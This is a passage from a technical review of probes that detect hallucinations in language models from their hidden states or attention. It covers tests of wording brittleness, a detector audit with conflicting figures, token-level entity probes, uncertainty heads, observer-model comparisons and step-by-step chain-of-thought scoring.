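A probe might also fail because the model's hidden states reflect the familiar wording of a sentence instead of the fact it expresses. Azaria and Mitchell's examples hint at this. Their probe scored "Kevin Durant is a basketball player" at 0.99, and at 0.71 when the surname had a typo. It scored a version that called him a "basketeer", a rare word for the same thing, at only 0.05.

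Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, tested this systematically with ten models and four datasets. They added typos and stray punctuation to statements, rearranged them into the word order of the *Star Wars* character Yoda, negated them, or translated them into French and Spanish. They measured how unfamiliar the altered statements were by their *perplexity*, which is higher when a text is less predictable to the model. A perplexity of 10 means that the model gave the tokens a geometric mean probability of one in ten. They trained and tested new probes on the altered statements, so a low score couldn't simply be the result of using a probe trained on a different format.

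Linear and non-linear probes on Llama 3.1 8B had an AUROC of at least 0.96 on the original statements from Azaria and Mitchell's dataset. Their scores fell as perplexity rose, and P(True)'s scores fell faster. The probes' scores fell on all four datasets, and about as steeply on questions the model answered correctly as on the full set. The non-linear probe's scores fell most steeply on the largest model, Llama 3.1 70B.

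Haller and colleagues conclude that the models' knowledge is itself shallow and tied to particular phrasings, but the evidence is mixed. Translation hurt the probes without raising perplexity, so unfamiliar wording can't be the whole explanation, and a typo in a name can remove the information needed to identify the fact. Negation made no difference to the retrained non-linear probe. Earlier researchers had found that SAPLMA's probes failed on negated statements, and this result suggests that the fault lay in those trained probes, not in the models' hidden states. Either way, a probe's score can change with the wording even when the facts stay the same.

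### An audit of 22 detectors

Poor transfer would matter less if probes worked reliably on the kind of data they were trained on. Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026), in *PARALLAX*, examined whether the field's high scores are justified. They compared 22 detection methods on six datasets, using 12 open models with 3.8 to 72 billion parameters. They ran all 22 methods only on Llama 3.3 70B. They tested the other 11 models with a handful of methods on two of the datasets.

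The audit found a flaw in how researchers use four of the datasets: HaluEval, MedHallu, TruthfulQA and a set of questions about legal cases. The prompts contain both the right answer and a wrong one. It is as if a test asked who won the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature and then listed Fosse as the correct answer and Murakami as the hallucination. A detector could succeed by matching words, so its success doesn't show whether the model knew the answer.

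To test how well word-matching alone could do, Hussain and Kantarcioglu built a control called TXTEMB. It represents each answer by its word counts, with more weight on rare words, and computes how similar the answer is to the reference. (Their published formula gives only one number for each pair of answers, so this is presumably what they did.) The control uses no information from inside a model, but its AUROC on HaluEval was 0.98.

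However, the control uses the reference answer, so it has access to the truth. Its score shows that the prompt contains enough information to solve the task, but not that any particular probe solved it using that information. SAPLMA, for instance, scored only 0.54 on HaluEval.

The evidence is more direct for DRIFT, a probe that Hussain and Kantarcioglu designed themselves. It averages the hidden states over an answer's tokens at four layers, between 60% and 85% of the way through the model, then feeds the differences between each pair of layers to a linear probe. DRIFT scored 0.96 on HaluEval, but the score fell to 0.62 when the model wrote its own answers instead.

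Hussain and Kantarcioglu attribute the fall to the answers in the prompt. Some of it may also be because ChatGPT wrote HaluEval's wrong answers on purpose, and those may be easier to detect than the model's own mistakes. Either way, 0.62 is the better guide to how well DRIFT would work in practice.

In the other two datasets, HaluBench and RAGTruth, models wrote the answers freely, and a judging model or human experts then labelled them. The table gives the AUROC of selected methods on Llama 3.3 70B.

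| Method | HaluEval | MedHallu | TruthfulQA | Legal | RAGTruth | HaluBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAPLMA | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.91 |
| DRIFT | 0.96 | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.91 |
| Activation variance | 0.69 | 0.57 | 0.27 | 0.64 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| P(True) | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| SelfCheckGPT | 0.43 | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Text control (TXTEMB) | 0.98 | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.89 | n/a | 0.77 |

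SAPLMA's 0.91 on HaluBench is the most encouraging result. SAPLMA also did well on other models, averaging 0.88 across all 12, the same as DRIFT. The version of SAPLMA tested here was a linear probe on a single layer, simpler than the original network. A version of DRIFT that used the hidden states directly, without taking differences, did just as well. The useful information therefore seems to be in the upper layers themselves, and elaborate processing added little.

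The same two probes did no better than guessing on RAGTruth, a dataset of replies that systems wrote after retrieving passages. Its labels record whether the passages support each reply, not whether the reply is true, so a probe could track truth perfectly and still do badly. But these probes had trained on RAGTruth's own labels, so their failure suggests that they couldn't detect whether the passages supported a reply either.

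The low scores of SelfCheckGPT and P(True) are harder to interpret. RAGTruth's labels date from 2024, before Llama 3.3 70B was released, so Llama was presumably evaluating answers written by other models. Resampling measures a model's uncertainty about its own answer, and Llama's uncertainty need not match another model's mistakes. The results are therefore weak evidence against using these methods on a model's own output.

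Hussain and Kantarcioglu also trained DRIFT on each dataset and tested it on every other one. The rows below are the training datasets and the columns are the test datasets.

| Trained on | HaluEval | MedHallu | TruthfulQA | Legal | RAGTruth | HaluBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | 0.64 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.73 |
| MedHallu | 0.49 | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.33 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
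| Legal | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.35 |
| RAGTruth | 0.45 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.31 |
| HaluBench | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.80 |

The 30 scores for a new dataset average 0.50, the same as guessing. Some are much lower. A probe trained on RAGTruth scored 0.31 on HaluBench, so it usually rated false answers as safer than true ones.

### Numbers that disagree

The audit has errors of its own, and some affect its main conclusions. Hussain and Kantarcioglu write that all 22 methods score between 0.43 and 0.57 on RAGTruth, which they call an unsolved benchmark for this kind of detection. But their results table and the longer one in the appendix both give 0.78 for activation variance, a method that samples ten answers and trains a probe on how much the hidden states vary between them. Either this method works fairly well on RAGTruth and the claim is wrong, or the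 figure is a mistake and the other numbers in the results table deserve less trust. PRISM also falls outside the range, at 0.39.

The reported scores for the text control also conflict. One figure shows about 0.50 on datasets with freely written answers, which would mean that wording doesn't help separate true answers from false ones, but the results table lists 0.77 for HaluBench. The higher number is probably correct, because Hussain and Kantarcioglu report elsewhere that DRIFT beat the control on HaluBench by 0.144, and subtracting that from DRIFT's 0.915 gives 0.771. If so, wording alone separates many of HaluBench's true and false answers, and SAPLMA's 0.91 is less impressive than it would be against a control at 0.50.

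The transfer results don't match the main results either. Trained and tested on HaluEval, DRIFT scored 0.64 in the transfer table, 0.96 in the main table and 0.91 in a third. For MedHallu, the three scores are 0.40, 0.55 and 0.89. Hussain and Kantarcioglu also cite the 0.73 from HaluEval to HaluBench as transfer between datasets of the same type, but only HaluEval puts the answers in the prompt. That score is the best transfer result in the table, and it contradicts their claim that probes fail to transfer between types.

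Their own rule requires a method to beat the text control by at least 0.05 to count as detecting anything beyond wording. DRIFT beats the control by only 0.04 on TruthfulQA, but they still describe the result as a real internal signal. SAPLMA passes with a margin of 0.06.

The result for PRISM is weak evidence about the original method, because Hussain and Kantarcioglu may have tested a different version. Their bibliography lists PRISM with a different title and different authors from Zhang and colleagues' paper, and at one point they describe it as a cross-attention architecture, although the real method only changes the prompt.

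The finding about answers in the prompt doesn't depend on any of these numbers, because anyone can check it by reading the prompts. Orgad and colleagues independently also found poor transfer. The exact scores and the ranking of the 22 methods need to be corrected or replicated before anyone relies on them.

### What hidden states add to the output

A probe can do well by itself and still be of little use if the answer's text and token probabilities contain the same clues. Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, therefore measured how much hidden states add to everything visible from outside. They divided the visible information into five groups:

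- the answer itself, such as the letter that the model chose;
- its form, such as its length;
- its text;
- signals from generating it, including token probabilities and agreement between repeated answers;
- the prompt.

They trained a simple classifier on each group and another to combine the five scores. They then added a sixth score, from a linear probe on the hidden states, and trained the combining classifier again. The difference on the same test questions is the added value:

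gain = AUROC(output and hidden states) − AUROC(output alone)

The two tasks come from cybersecurity. In the recall task, a model reads a description of an attack technique or a software weakness and supplies its identifier from a public catalogue. An answer counts as an error only if it contains an identifier that doesn't exist, so a real identifier for the wrong weakness passes. The other task is answering multiple-choice questions. In the table's multiple-choice rows, the visible information includes the model's full response.

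| Task and model | Output alone | Hidden states alone | Both | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall, Qwen2.5 7B | 0.989 | 0.944 | 0.991 | 0.002 |
| Recall, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.971 | 0.915 | 0.975 | 0.004 |
| Multiple choice, Qwen2.5 7B | 0.822 | 0.829 | 0.850 | 0.028 |
| Multiple choice, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.769 | 0.792 | 0.808 | 0.039 |

Li and colleagues summarise the gains from adding hidden states to the output as about 0.004 on recall and 0.039 on multiple choice. Qwen's gain on recall reaches 0.004 only with a different probe, which reads a separate statement that the identifier exists. The hidden states alone scored higher on recall than on multiple choice, but they added less on recall because the output already provided nearly all the information.

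On recall, Qwen's output alone scored 0.011 below a perfect 1.0, so no addition could have gained more than that. The two tasks look more alike if we compare gains as a share of the remaining distance to 1.0. By that measure, all the gains in the table are between 14% and 17%.

The baseline on recall is high because the same identifiers appear in both the training and the test data, so a classifier could learn which ones are fake. One that saw only the identifiers in Qwen's answers had an AUROC of 0.983. Li and colleagues also ran a version that tested each identifier with its vocabulary group left out of the training data. In that version, the output alone scored 0.81, and hidden states added 0.03. It changes what counts as an error, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that hidden states help more when the classifier can't rely on having memorised the fakes.

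A weak baseline can make hidden states look far more useful than they are. When Li and colleagues removed token probabilities and other generation signals from Qwen's multiple-choice test, the score from the output alone fell to 0.57. The gain from adding hidden states rose from 0.03 to 0.26, but the combined detector's score fell from 0.85 to 0.83. Most of the larger gain came from information that the generation signals had previously supplied.

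A probe can still be useful despite the small gain. It needs only the hidden states from a single answer, whereas the generation signals include agreement between several sampled answers, which takes extra computation. On multiple choice, the probe alone did slightly better than all the visible information combined.

Both models are small by current standards. Hussain and Kantarcioglu found that DRIFT did better on TruthfulQA with some larger models, scoring 0.81 for Qwen2.5 72B and 0.59 for Gemma 3 4B, so the hidden states of a frontier model might add more. But a frontier model's token probabilities and repeated answers might also be more informative, which would leave less for the hidden states to add. Cybersecurity is also an unusual subject, because identifiers can be checked against a fixed catalogue and the same invented ones recur. A model that writes biographies can invent a different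 date or employer for every person, so a classifier would have no list to memorise. Li and colleagues also left semantic entropy and SelfCheckGPT out of the visible information, so a fuller baseline might shrink the gains further.

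## Flagging invented names and dates as they are written

*Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) describes a probe that scores each token as the model writes it. Unlike a probe that scores a whole answer, it shows which part to distrust. It looks for false entities, such as names, dates, places, quantities and citations, rather than false claims. Entities are easier to flag during writing because they occupy specific tokens, while a claim is complete only when its sentence ends. Checkers also usually reword a claim before looking it up, so it no longer lines up with the tokens the model wrote. Obeso and colleagues argue that checking entities still covers most errors, because false claims typically contain an invented or misused entity.

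### Labels from a web search

To get text with many errors, the researchers asked models for long, detailed answers about research topics, famous people and court cases. Claude 4 Sonnet then searched the web, picked out the entities in each answer and marked each one "Supported", "Not Supported" or "Insufficient Information". The researchers told it to count a real name as an error if it was wrong in context, such as Haruki Murakami in a sentence about who won the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature. For training, they treated both "Not Supported" and "Insufficient Information" as hallucinated.

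In one example, Llama 3.1 8B described the US Supreme Court case *Riley v. California*. The search confirmed the case citation and the city, San Diego. It contradicted the victim's name and the date of the shooting, which the model gave as April 13, 2010 instead of August 2, 2009. The model also wrote that Riley's phone was a BlackBerry Curve 8330. The sources mention only a phone, so this detail is labeled a hallucination even though it could be true.

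### One date, token by token

The basic version is a linear probe on a layer about 95% of the way through the model. The table shows made-up scores for the end of the phrase "a shooting incident that occurred on April 13, 2010".

| Token | Part of an entity? | Probe's score |
|---|---|---|
| occurred | No | 0.02 |
| on | No | 0.04 |
| April | Yes | 0.30 |
| 13 | Yes | 0.60 |
| , | Yes | 0.40 |
| 2010 | Yes | 0.85 |

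The score for the whole date is the highest score of any token in it, 0.85. A system that flags scores above 0.5 would flag this date at "13", before the model had written the year. The score for "April" doesn't depend on the year, because the hidden state at a token reflects only the text up to that token.

The label covers the whole date, but the mistake may be in only part of it. In "born in 2002", for instance, perhaps only the last digits are wrong. If training penalised a low score on every token of a false entity, the penalty for a score *p* would be −ln *p*, and the four tokens of the date would add up to 1.20 + 0.51 + 0.92 + 0.16 = 2.79. That would push the probe to give high scores to "April" and the comma too. Penalising only the highest score gives 0.16, so the probe can concentrate on the most informative token. For a true entity, the penalty is −ln(1 − highest score), which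 keeps all its tokens low. Obeso and colleagues combine the two approaches:

loss = (1 − ω) × (penalties for all tokens) + ω × (penalties for the highest score in each entity)

During training, ω rises from 0 to 1. In the first part, tokens inside entities count ten times as much as other tokens, which are far more common.

The linear probe uses hidden states the model already computes, so it adds almost no computation and doesn't change the text. A stronger version also trains *LoRA adapters*, small sets of extra weights in the layers below the probe, which affect what the model writes. Trained without constraints, the adapters lowered Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on MMLU from 70.9% to 63.4%. Adding a penalty for departing from the original model's token probabilities raised it to 71.2% and lowered the AUROC on long answers by only 0.004.

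### How well the probes did

The table gives results for Llama 3.3 70B. LongFact consists of requests for long factual answers, HealthBench of medical questions, and MATH of maths problems. The probes were not trained on HealthBench or MATH. The last column shows how many false items the LoRA version caught when it wrongly flagged 10% of the true ones.

| Test | AUROC, semantic entropy | AUROC, linear probe | AUROC, LoRA probe | Caught at 10% false alarms |
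|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 72% |
| HealthBench | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 71% |
| TriviaQA | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 95% |
| MATH | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 65% |

The comparison with semantic entropy on long answers is probably unfair. The researchers cut each answer just before an entity, sampled ten continuations and measured how much they differed in meaning. Continuations can differ because the model is unsure, but also because many true statements could come next. Farquhar and colleagues avoided this problem in their own biography test by asking a specific question about each claim.

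Another reason the trivia scores overstate how well detectors work is that Obeso and colleagues kept only questions that the model got right in all five attempts or wrong in all five. A detector could therefore score well just by recognising hard questions.

The result on MATH suggests that the probes learned to detect more than invented names. The test scores each solution by its most suspicious token and checks only whether the final answer is correct, so it doesn't show that the probe finds the faulty step. With Llama 3.1 8B, the linear probe and semantic entropy both scored about 0.85.

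Asking the models whether a sentence from their own answer contained a hallucination worked much worse on long text, with an AUROC between 0.58 and 0.68. Training them to answer that question barely helped. *Simple Factuality Probes Detect Hallucinations in Long-Form Natural Language Generation* (Han, Band and colleagues, 2025) also reports that hidden states predict errors in long answers, in models with up to 405 billion parameters. The probes performed about as well as methods that sample many answers, with up to 100 times less computation.

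### Stopping when the probe fires

A probe that runs while the model writes can also stop it from finishing a false answer. Obeso and colleagues tested this on SimpleQA by replacing the answer with "I don't know" whenever a token scored above 0.5. Llama 3.3 70B then correctly answered 50.4% of the questions it attempted, up from 27.9%, but it attempted only 19.1% of all questions, down from 76.1%.

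| Per 100 questions | Right | Wrong | Not attempted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the probe | 21 | 55 | 24 |
| With the probe | 10 | 9 | 81 |

The probe removed more than four in five wrong answers, but also more than half of the right ones. Under AA-Omniscience's scoring method, this raises the net score from −34 to about 0, which is no better than never answering.

The probe's scores were badly calibrated on SimpleQA questions. Qwen2.5 7B was right on only 11.3% of the questions it still attempted, although every token in those answers had scored below 0.5. SimpleQA is hard for these models, so a threshold that works on ordinary text may let through mostly errors there.

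### Uncertainty heads

Shelmanov, Fadeeva and colleagues (2025), in *A Head to Predict and a Head to Question*, score whole claims instead. The lead author works at MBZUAI, a university in Abu Dhabi that specialises in AI. Their *uncertainty head* is a small network that attaches to an existing model without changing its text. It doesn't read hidden states. For each token, it uses the probabilities of the likeliest tokens and the *attention weights* on up to five preceding tokens. Attention weights determine how much each earlier token contributes when the model processes the current one. The head then works in three steps:

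1. Another model splits the answer into claims and records which tokens belong to each.
2. The head marks the tokens of one claim and processes them together with the rest of the text.
3. It averages the results over the claim's tokens and converts them into a probability that the claim is false.

In the paper's illustration, a model writes that Madonna won 20 Grammy Awards and a Golden Globe. The head scores the false Grammy claim 0.91 and the Golden Globe claim 0.31.

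Detector heads trained on hidden states began to overfit after one to three passes through the training data. In MBZUAI's *Truth from uncertainty* (2025), Shelmanov explains that such a detector tends to memorise which topics the model handles well instead of learning a general sign of confidence. Detectors that use attention weights seem less prone to this. The clearest evidence comes from a test in which the researchers trained detectors for Gemma 2 9B on English biographies and tested them on Russian, Chinese and German ones. They measured the area under the precision-recall curve (PR-AUC), roughly the share of flags that are right, averaged over all levels of recall. Random guessing gives a PR-AUC equal to the share of claims that are false, not 0.5.

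| Language | Guessing | Best untrained method | SAPLMA (hidden states) | Lookback Lens (attention) | Uncertainty head |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.13 | 0.31 | 0.34 | 0.36 | 0.46 |
| Russian | 0.34 | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Chinese | 0.23 | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.48 | 0.56 |
| German | 0.15 | 0.31 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.46 |

MBZUAI reports leads of 9 to 13% over "other systems" in the three new languages, but those systems are untrained methods. Lookback Lens, an older detector that also uses attention weights, did about as well in Russian.

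The head adds about 5% to the time a model takes to write and score an answer, not counting the time to split it into claims. It scores a claim only once the claim is complete, so it can't stop a false date halfway through, although Shelmanov and colleagues have released versions that score tokens. They acknowledge that the heads can't help when a model is confident in misinformation it learned in training. *Efficient Hallucination Detection for LLMs Using Uncertainty-Aware Attention Heads* describes a newer method that needs no labelled data and adds less than 1% to the computation, but scores only whole outputs.

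### Whose knowledge does the probe read?

Obeso and colleagues tested their LoRA probes on text that other models had written, and the AUROC was usually only 0.02 to 0.04 lower than on the model's own text. Llama has no access to Gemma's hidden states when it processes an answer by Gemma, so most of what the probe uses must be available to any model that processes the text. The probes therefore don't depend mainly on a signal inside the writing model that it is making something up. Probes on larger models did better, which suggests that what the processing model has learned matters.

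Gupta and Buscaldi (2026), in *External Observers May See More Clearly*, compared self-detection with detection by a second model in finding the token where a hallucination starts. Mistral 7B answered questions using supplied passages. The researchers trained classifiers on Mistral's hidden states and on those of SmolLM2, a smaller model (1.7 billion parameters), as it read the same text. Some classifiers classified each token separately. Others processed the tokens in sequence, and some of these also ruled out impossible patterns, such as a hallucination that continues without having started. The table shows the PR-AUC.

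| Classifier | Mistral's own states | SmolLM2's states |
|---|---|---|
| Separate tokens | 0.172 | 0.130 |
| Sequence | 0.205 | 0.193 |
| Sequence with rules | 0.172 | 0.227 |
| Sequence with rules and attention | 0.221 | 0.242 |
| BERT with rules | 0.043 | 0.079 |
| Guessing | 0.005 | 0.005 |

The smaller model's best score is only 0.02 higher than Mistral's best, on a test with 57 starting points among 11,914 tokens and a single training run. The choice of layers could change the score by more than that. When Gupta and Buscaldi replaced their selected layers with random ones in a test of SmolLM2 on its own text, the simplest classifier's score rose from 0.33 to 0.38. The experiment shows no sign of an advantage for the model that wrote the text, but it doesn't establish that outside models are better at flagging invented names and dates.

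The labels in this test record whether the supplied passages support the text, which any reader of the passages can judge. In *Grounding Probes*, Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026) have an observer model read the passages, the question and the finished answer, and use a linear probe on its hidden states to predict whether the answer contains anything unsupported. *A Single Direction of Truth* (2025) had already used an observer in a similar way. On RAGTruth, the probe in *Grounding Probes* had an AUROC of 0.88 to 0.89 with four different observers, and it worked on answers from six models. Hussain and Kantarcioglu had found probes no better than guessing on the same dataset, probably because of how they set them up. *Grounding Probes* didn't test the writing models' own hidden states under the same conditions, so its result doesn't show whether those or an observer's work better.

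*Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports a much larger gap in favour of outside evidence. Linear probes on the writing model's hidden states had an AUROC of only 0.54 to 0.57, while 33 features computed without those states did far better. A weak probe may miss information that is present, and Obeso and colleagues got 0.87 from a linear probe on names and dates, so the paper goes too far in concluding that a model doesn't "know" it is hallucinating.

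Still, their 0.87 is not evidence of private knowledge either, because they didn't compare the probe with a classifier trained only on the text. Such a comparison can change the conclusion. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026), ten visible features of an answer, such as its length and completeness, predicted correctness with a score of 0.95, while the hidden states of a 4-billion-parameter model scored 0.82. The models in that study often failed by writing fragments, so their errors were easy to see.

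The observer experiments show little sign of the privileged access that Song and colleagues require for introspection, and they suggest that detectors of invented details don't need it. An observer has the practical advantage that it can check a model whose hidden states are secret, but it may miss false facts that both models have learned.

### The case for private knowledge

Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues argue that tests like these can hide private knowledge (*Masked by Consensus*, 2026). They trained probes to predict from a question alone whether a model would answer it correctly. Probes on another model's hidden states predicted this about as well as probes on the model's own. However, the models were right or wrong together on about 80% of factual questions, so a sign that Qwen knows an answer also predicts that Llama does.

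They therefore looked separately at questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. On these questions, a model's own hidden states gave better predictions in all nine combinations of three models and three sets of factual questions. In a later comparison that added a larger model, the gains in AUROC on TriviaQA and HotpotQA were between 0.015 and 0.034. There was no advantage on maths problems, perhaps because their difficulty depends more on their structure than on what a particular model has memorised.

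This is decent evidence that models have some private information about which facts they can recall. The size of the advantage is harder to interpret, because on these questions any sign that the other model can recall the answer leads to the wrong prediction, which lowers the other model's score and widens the gap. The probes also ran on the question before the model had written anything, so they predicted whether it would answer correctly rather than detecting a false detail.

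*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) comes closer to detecting errors during writing. Hidden states did not beat every text-only method across different questions, but they still carried a signal when comparing two answers to the same question. None of these studies has combined the two ideas by testing a writer and an observer on names and dates that only one of them can recall. If the probe on the writer did clearly better in that test, it would be much stronger evidence that a model has information about its own errors that an observer lacks.

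### What the labels leave out

A probe learns from the errors that its labels mark, whichever model reads the text. In the false sentence "Lord Byron taught Ada Lovelace mathematics", both names are real and the mistake is in the relation between them. Obeso and colleagues acknowledge that their method isn't designed for such errors. Their labelling model sometimes marked a whole phrase, such as "elected to the National Academy of Sciences in 1946", but half of the marked passages were five tokens or shorter. The method also doesn't target contradictions with a supplied document, such as the wrong threshold in the mortgage example.

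The search-based labels contain mistakes too. A person who checked 50 of them agreed with 84%. In a larger test, the researchers planted 904 errors in reworded Wikipedia text. The labelling model found 729 (80.6%) and missed the rest because it never picked them out as entities to check. The main tests score only the entities the model picked out, so they don't show how many of the errors it missed a probe would catch.

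It also wrongly marked 15.8% of the unchanged entities as hallucinated. Suppose 300 of 1,000 entities in a model's text are false and these rates apply. The labels would mark 242 false entities and 111 true ones as hallucinated. A perfect probe would flag only the 242 false ones among these 353, so it would appear to catch 69% of the hallucinations, slightly less than the LoRA probe's 72% on LongFact. Some of that 72% may come from flagging true details that are hard to confirm online, as the model of Riley's phone might be.

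## Following a chain of reasoning step by step

A probe that flags invented names and dates scores each one separately. In a chain of thought, a single false premise can make many later steps wrong even if they add no new mistakes, and the model may also correct the error later. A score for reasoning therefore has to track how long an error affects the steps that follow. *Streaming Hallucination Detection in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) does this with two probes that each give a new score after every sentence.

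### One score for the step, one for the reasoning so far

The *step score* is the estimated probability that the current step adds something false or unsupported. The *prefix score* is the estimated probability that an error governs the reasoning so far, where the prefix is everything from the first step to the current one. With *h*ₜ for the hidden state at step *t*, the two scores are

step scoreₜ = *P*(step *t* adds an error | *h*ₜ)

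prefix scoreₜ = *P*(an error governs steps 1 to *t* | *h*ₜ, step scoreₜ)

A variant of the mortgage example shows the difference. In this variant, the guidelines reject anyone with a debt ratio above 0.6. The scores below are invented.

| Step | What the model writes | Adds an error? | Step score | Error governs the reasoning? | Prefix score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The applicant's debt ratio is 0.65. | No | 0.05 | No | 0.05 |
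| 2 | The guidelines set the limit at 0.7. | Yes | 0.80 | Yes | 0.70 |
| 3 | 0.65 is below 0.7. | No | 0.20 | Yes | 0.75 |
| 4 | On rereading the guidelines, the limit is 0.6. | No | 0.10 | No | 0.55 |
| 5 | 0.65 is above 0.6, so the bank should reject the application. | No | 0.05 | No | 0.30 |

The arithmetic in step 3 is correct, so its step score is low, but it uses the wrong limit, so the prefix score stays high. The model corrects itself at step 4, but the prefix score doesn't fall below 0.5 until step 5. Subtracting the prefix score from 1 gives a running reality-alignment score for the reasoning, which is 0.25 at step 3 and 0.70 at the end.

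### How the probes read a step

A common way to summarise reasoning is to average the hidden states of all the tokens so far. After 480 tokens, a new sentence of 20 tokens supplies only 4% of that average, so a new error barely changes it. Lu and colleagues use only the tokens of the current sentence. They also give later tokens more weight, because their hidden states reflect more of the sentence. In a sentence with *L* tokens, token *j* gets the weight

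*w*ⱼ = exp((*j* − 1)/(*L* − 1)) / Σₖ exp((*k* − 1)/(*L* − 1))

The weights add up to 1, and the last token always has about 2.7 times the weight of the first. With three tokens, the weights are 0.19, 0.31 and 0.51. The exact weighting seems to matter little, since a probe on Llama 3.1 8B that used only the last token of each sentence had an AUROC of 0.86, compared with 0.88 for the weighted version.

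Both probes read this weighted average, and the prefix probe also receives the step score. During training, the prefix probe pays a penalty for departing from its labels, with extra weight on the final step. It pays another whenever the step score is higher than the prefix score:

penalty = (step score − prefix score)² × (step score)²

If the step score is 0.9 and the prefix score is 0.4, the penalty is 0.20. If they are 0.3 and 0.1, it is 0.004, so low step scores have little effect. The penalty is zero when the prefix score is the higher of the two. It therefore pulls the prefix score up after a high step score but doesn't pull it down after a low one. This may be one reason the prefix score, in practice, rises quickly after an error and falls slowly after a correction.

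### How well the probes did

Three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters answered questions from existing datasets that require combining several facts or solving logic puzzles, and Claude 4.5 labelled every reasoning step. Lu and colleagues describe more than 10,000 chains with over 200,000 steps, of which more than 40,000 were hallucinated. But their table lists 9,900 questions, and only about 8,200 chains were left after filtering. The table below gives AUROC, with SAPLMA trained on the same step labels for comparison.

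| Model | SAPLMA, steps | Step score | Prefix score, all steps | Prefix score, final step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.73 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.82 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (8B version) | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.92 |

The step score beats SAPLMA by 0.02 to 0.05. The prefix score is much weaker at the end of Llama's chains than at earlier steps. A simple average over all tokens nearly matches the prefix score over all steps, scoring 0.87 for each model, but it scores only 0.61 at the end of Llama's chains.

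The paper also reports that the method correctly identifies 78% of chains as the reasoning unfolds. That figure matches Llama's accuracy at the final step, 78.0%, when the reasoning is already complete. It is also only about five points better than calling every chain wrong, since about 73% of Llama's final answers were wrong. The prefix score adds more for Qwen, where it was right on 76% of chains, compared with 67% for calling every chain wrong. For DeepSeek, it was right on 88% of chains, while calling every chain correct would have been right on about 52%.

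### Most early errors get through

The main reason to score reasoning while the model is still writing is to catch errors early, but the step probe misses the largest share of errors early in the chain. Lu and colleagues divided Llama's chains into thirds. With a threshold of 0.5, the probe found only about a third of the bad steps in the first third of a chain and over 80% in the last third. In both, about three quarters of the steps it flagged were bad.

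The published accuracy, precision and recall are enough to work out roughly what happened in every 1,000 steps.

| Part of the chain | Bad steps | Caught | Missed | Sound steps flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First third | 140 | 45 | 95 | 15 |
| Last third | 550 | 440 | 110 | 150 |

The probe catches more errors late in a chain, largely because it flags far more steps there. It flags about 6% of early steps and 59% of late ones, and it wrongly flags about a third of the sound late steps, compared with 2% of the sound early ones. Its AUROC falls from about 0.89 early in the chain to 0.82 late, so it is better at separating bad steps from sound ones at the start.

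Lu and colleagues attribute the low recall for early errors to weak and sparse evidence of them. The higher AUROC suggests that the fixed threshold is also a cause. A lower threshold for early steps would catch more of these errors but also produce more false alarms.

### Labels that depend on the final answer

Before labelling the steps, Claude was told whether the model's final answer was right. If the answer was wrong, Claude had to find the step where the reasoning went wrong and label the prefix as hallucinated at the last step. If the answer was right, Claude had to label the prefix as sound at the last step. Lu and colleagues discarded any chain whose labels broke this rule, along with chains that changed state without a plausible cause after five or more steps. Experts then checked 5% of the remaining data and agreed with more than 96% of the labels.

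The rule keeps the labels consistent, but it changes what the prefix score measures. Suppose the applicant's debt ratio were 0.75 and the model never corrected its false limit of 0.7. It would rightly reject the application, so the rule would require a final label of "sound", even though the model based its decision on the false limit. At the last step, the label depends only on whether the answer matches the reference. A probe trained on these labels partly learns to predict wrong final answers, and the difficulty of the question can also help predict those.

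One of the paper's two worked chains shows how much the labels depend on the reference answer being right. A puzzle asks which of five golfers finished second-to-last, and one printed clue is that Mya did. The model answered Mya, but the reference answer is Dan, so the chain counts as a failure and Claude had to mark its ending as hallucinated. Either the reference or the printed puzzle must be wrong. The reasoning does contradict itself, for example by placing Ana third, fourth and fifth at different points, so many of the labels may still be fair.

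At step 12 of the same chain, the model wrongly called two compatible clues inconsistent. Claude marked the step as sound, but the prefix score jumped from 0.24 to 0.52, 12 steps before the first error label. Lu and colleagues call this an early warning, but the probe could equally have caught an error that the label missed.

In the other worked chain, the model had to give the dates of the person who said "I think, therefore I am". After identifying Descartes, it invented a dispute about his birthplace, and the prefix score rose from 0.22 to 0.88. The model then returned to the question and gave the right years, 1596 to 1650. Eight sound steps later, at the end of the chain, the prefix score was still 0.71, so a system that rejects chains scoring above 0.5 would have rejected a correct answer.

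### Would the text alone have done as well?

Lu and colleagues didn't compare their probes with a classifier that reads only the text. The closest comparison is a probe on 32 statistics of the token probabilities, which scored 0.75 on Llama's steps, while the probe on hidden states scored 0.88. So the hidden states contain more information than the probabilities do, but the extra information could also be visible in the wording. The golf chain, for example, is full of revisions and contradictions that any reader would notice.

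The scores for different layers also suggest that the probe relies on wording. At layer 2, which Lu and colleagues say mostly handles individual words, the probe already reached 0.83 on Llama and 0.90 on DeepSeek, compared with 0.88 and 0.93 at the best layers.

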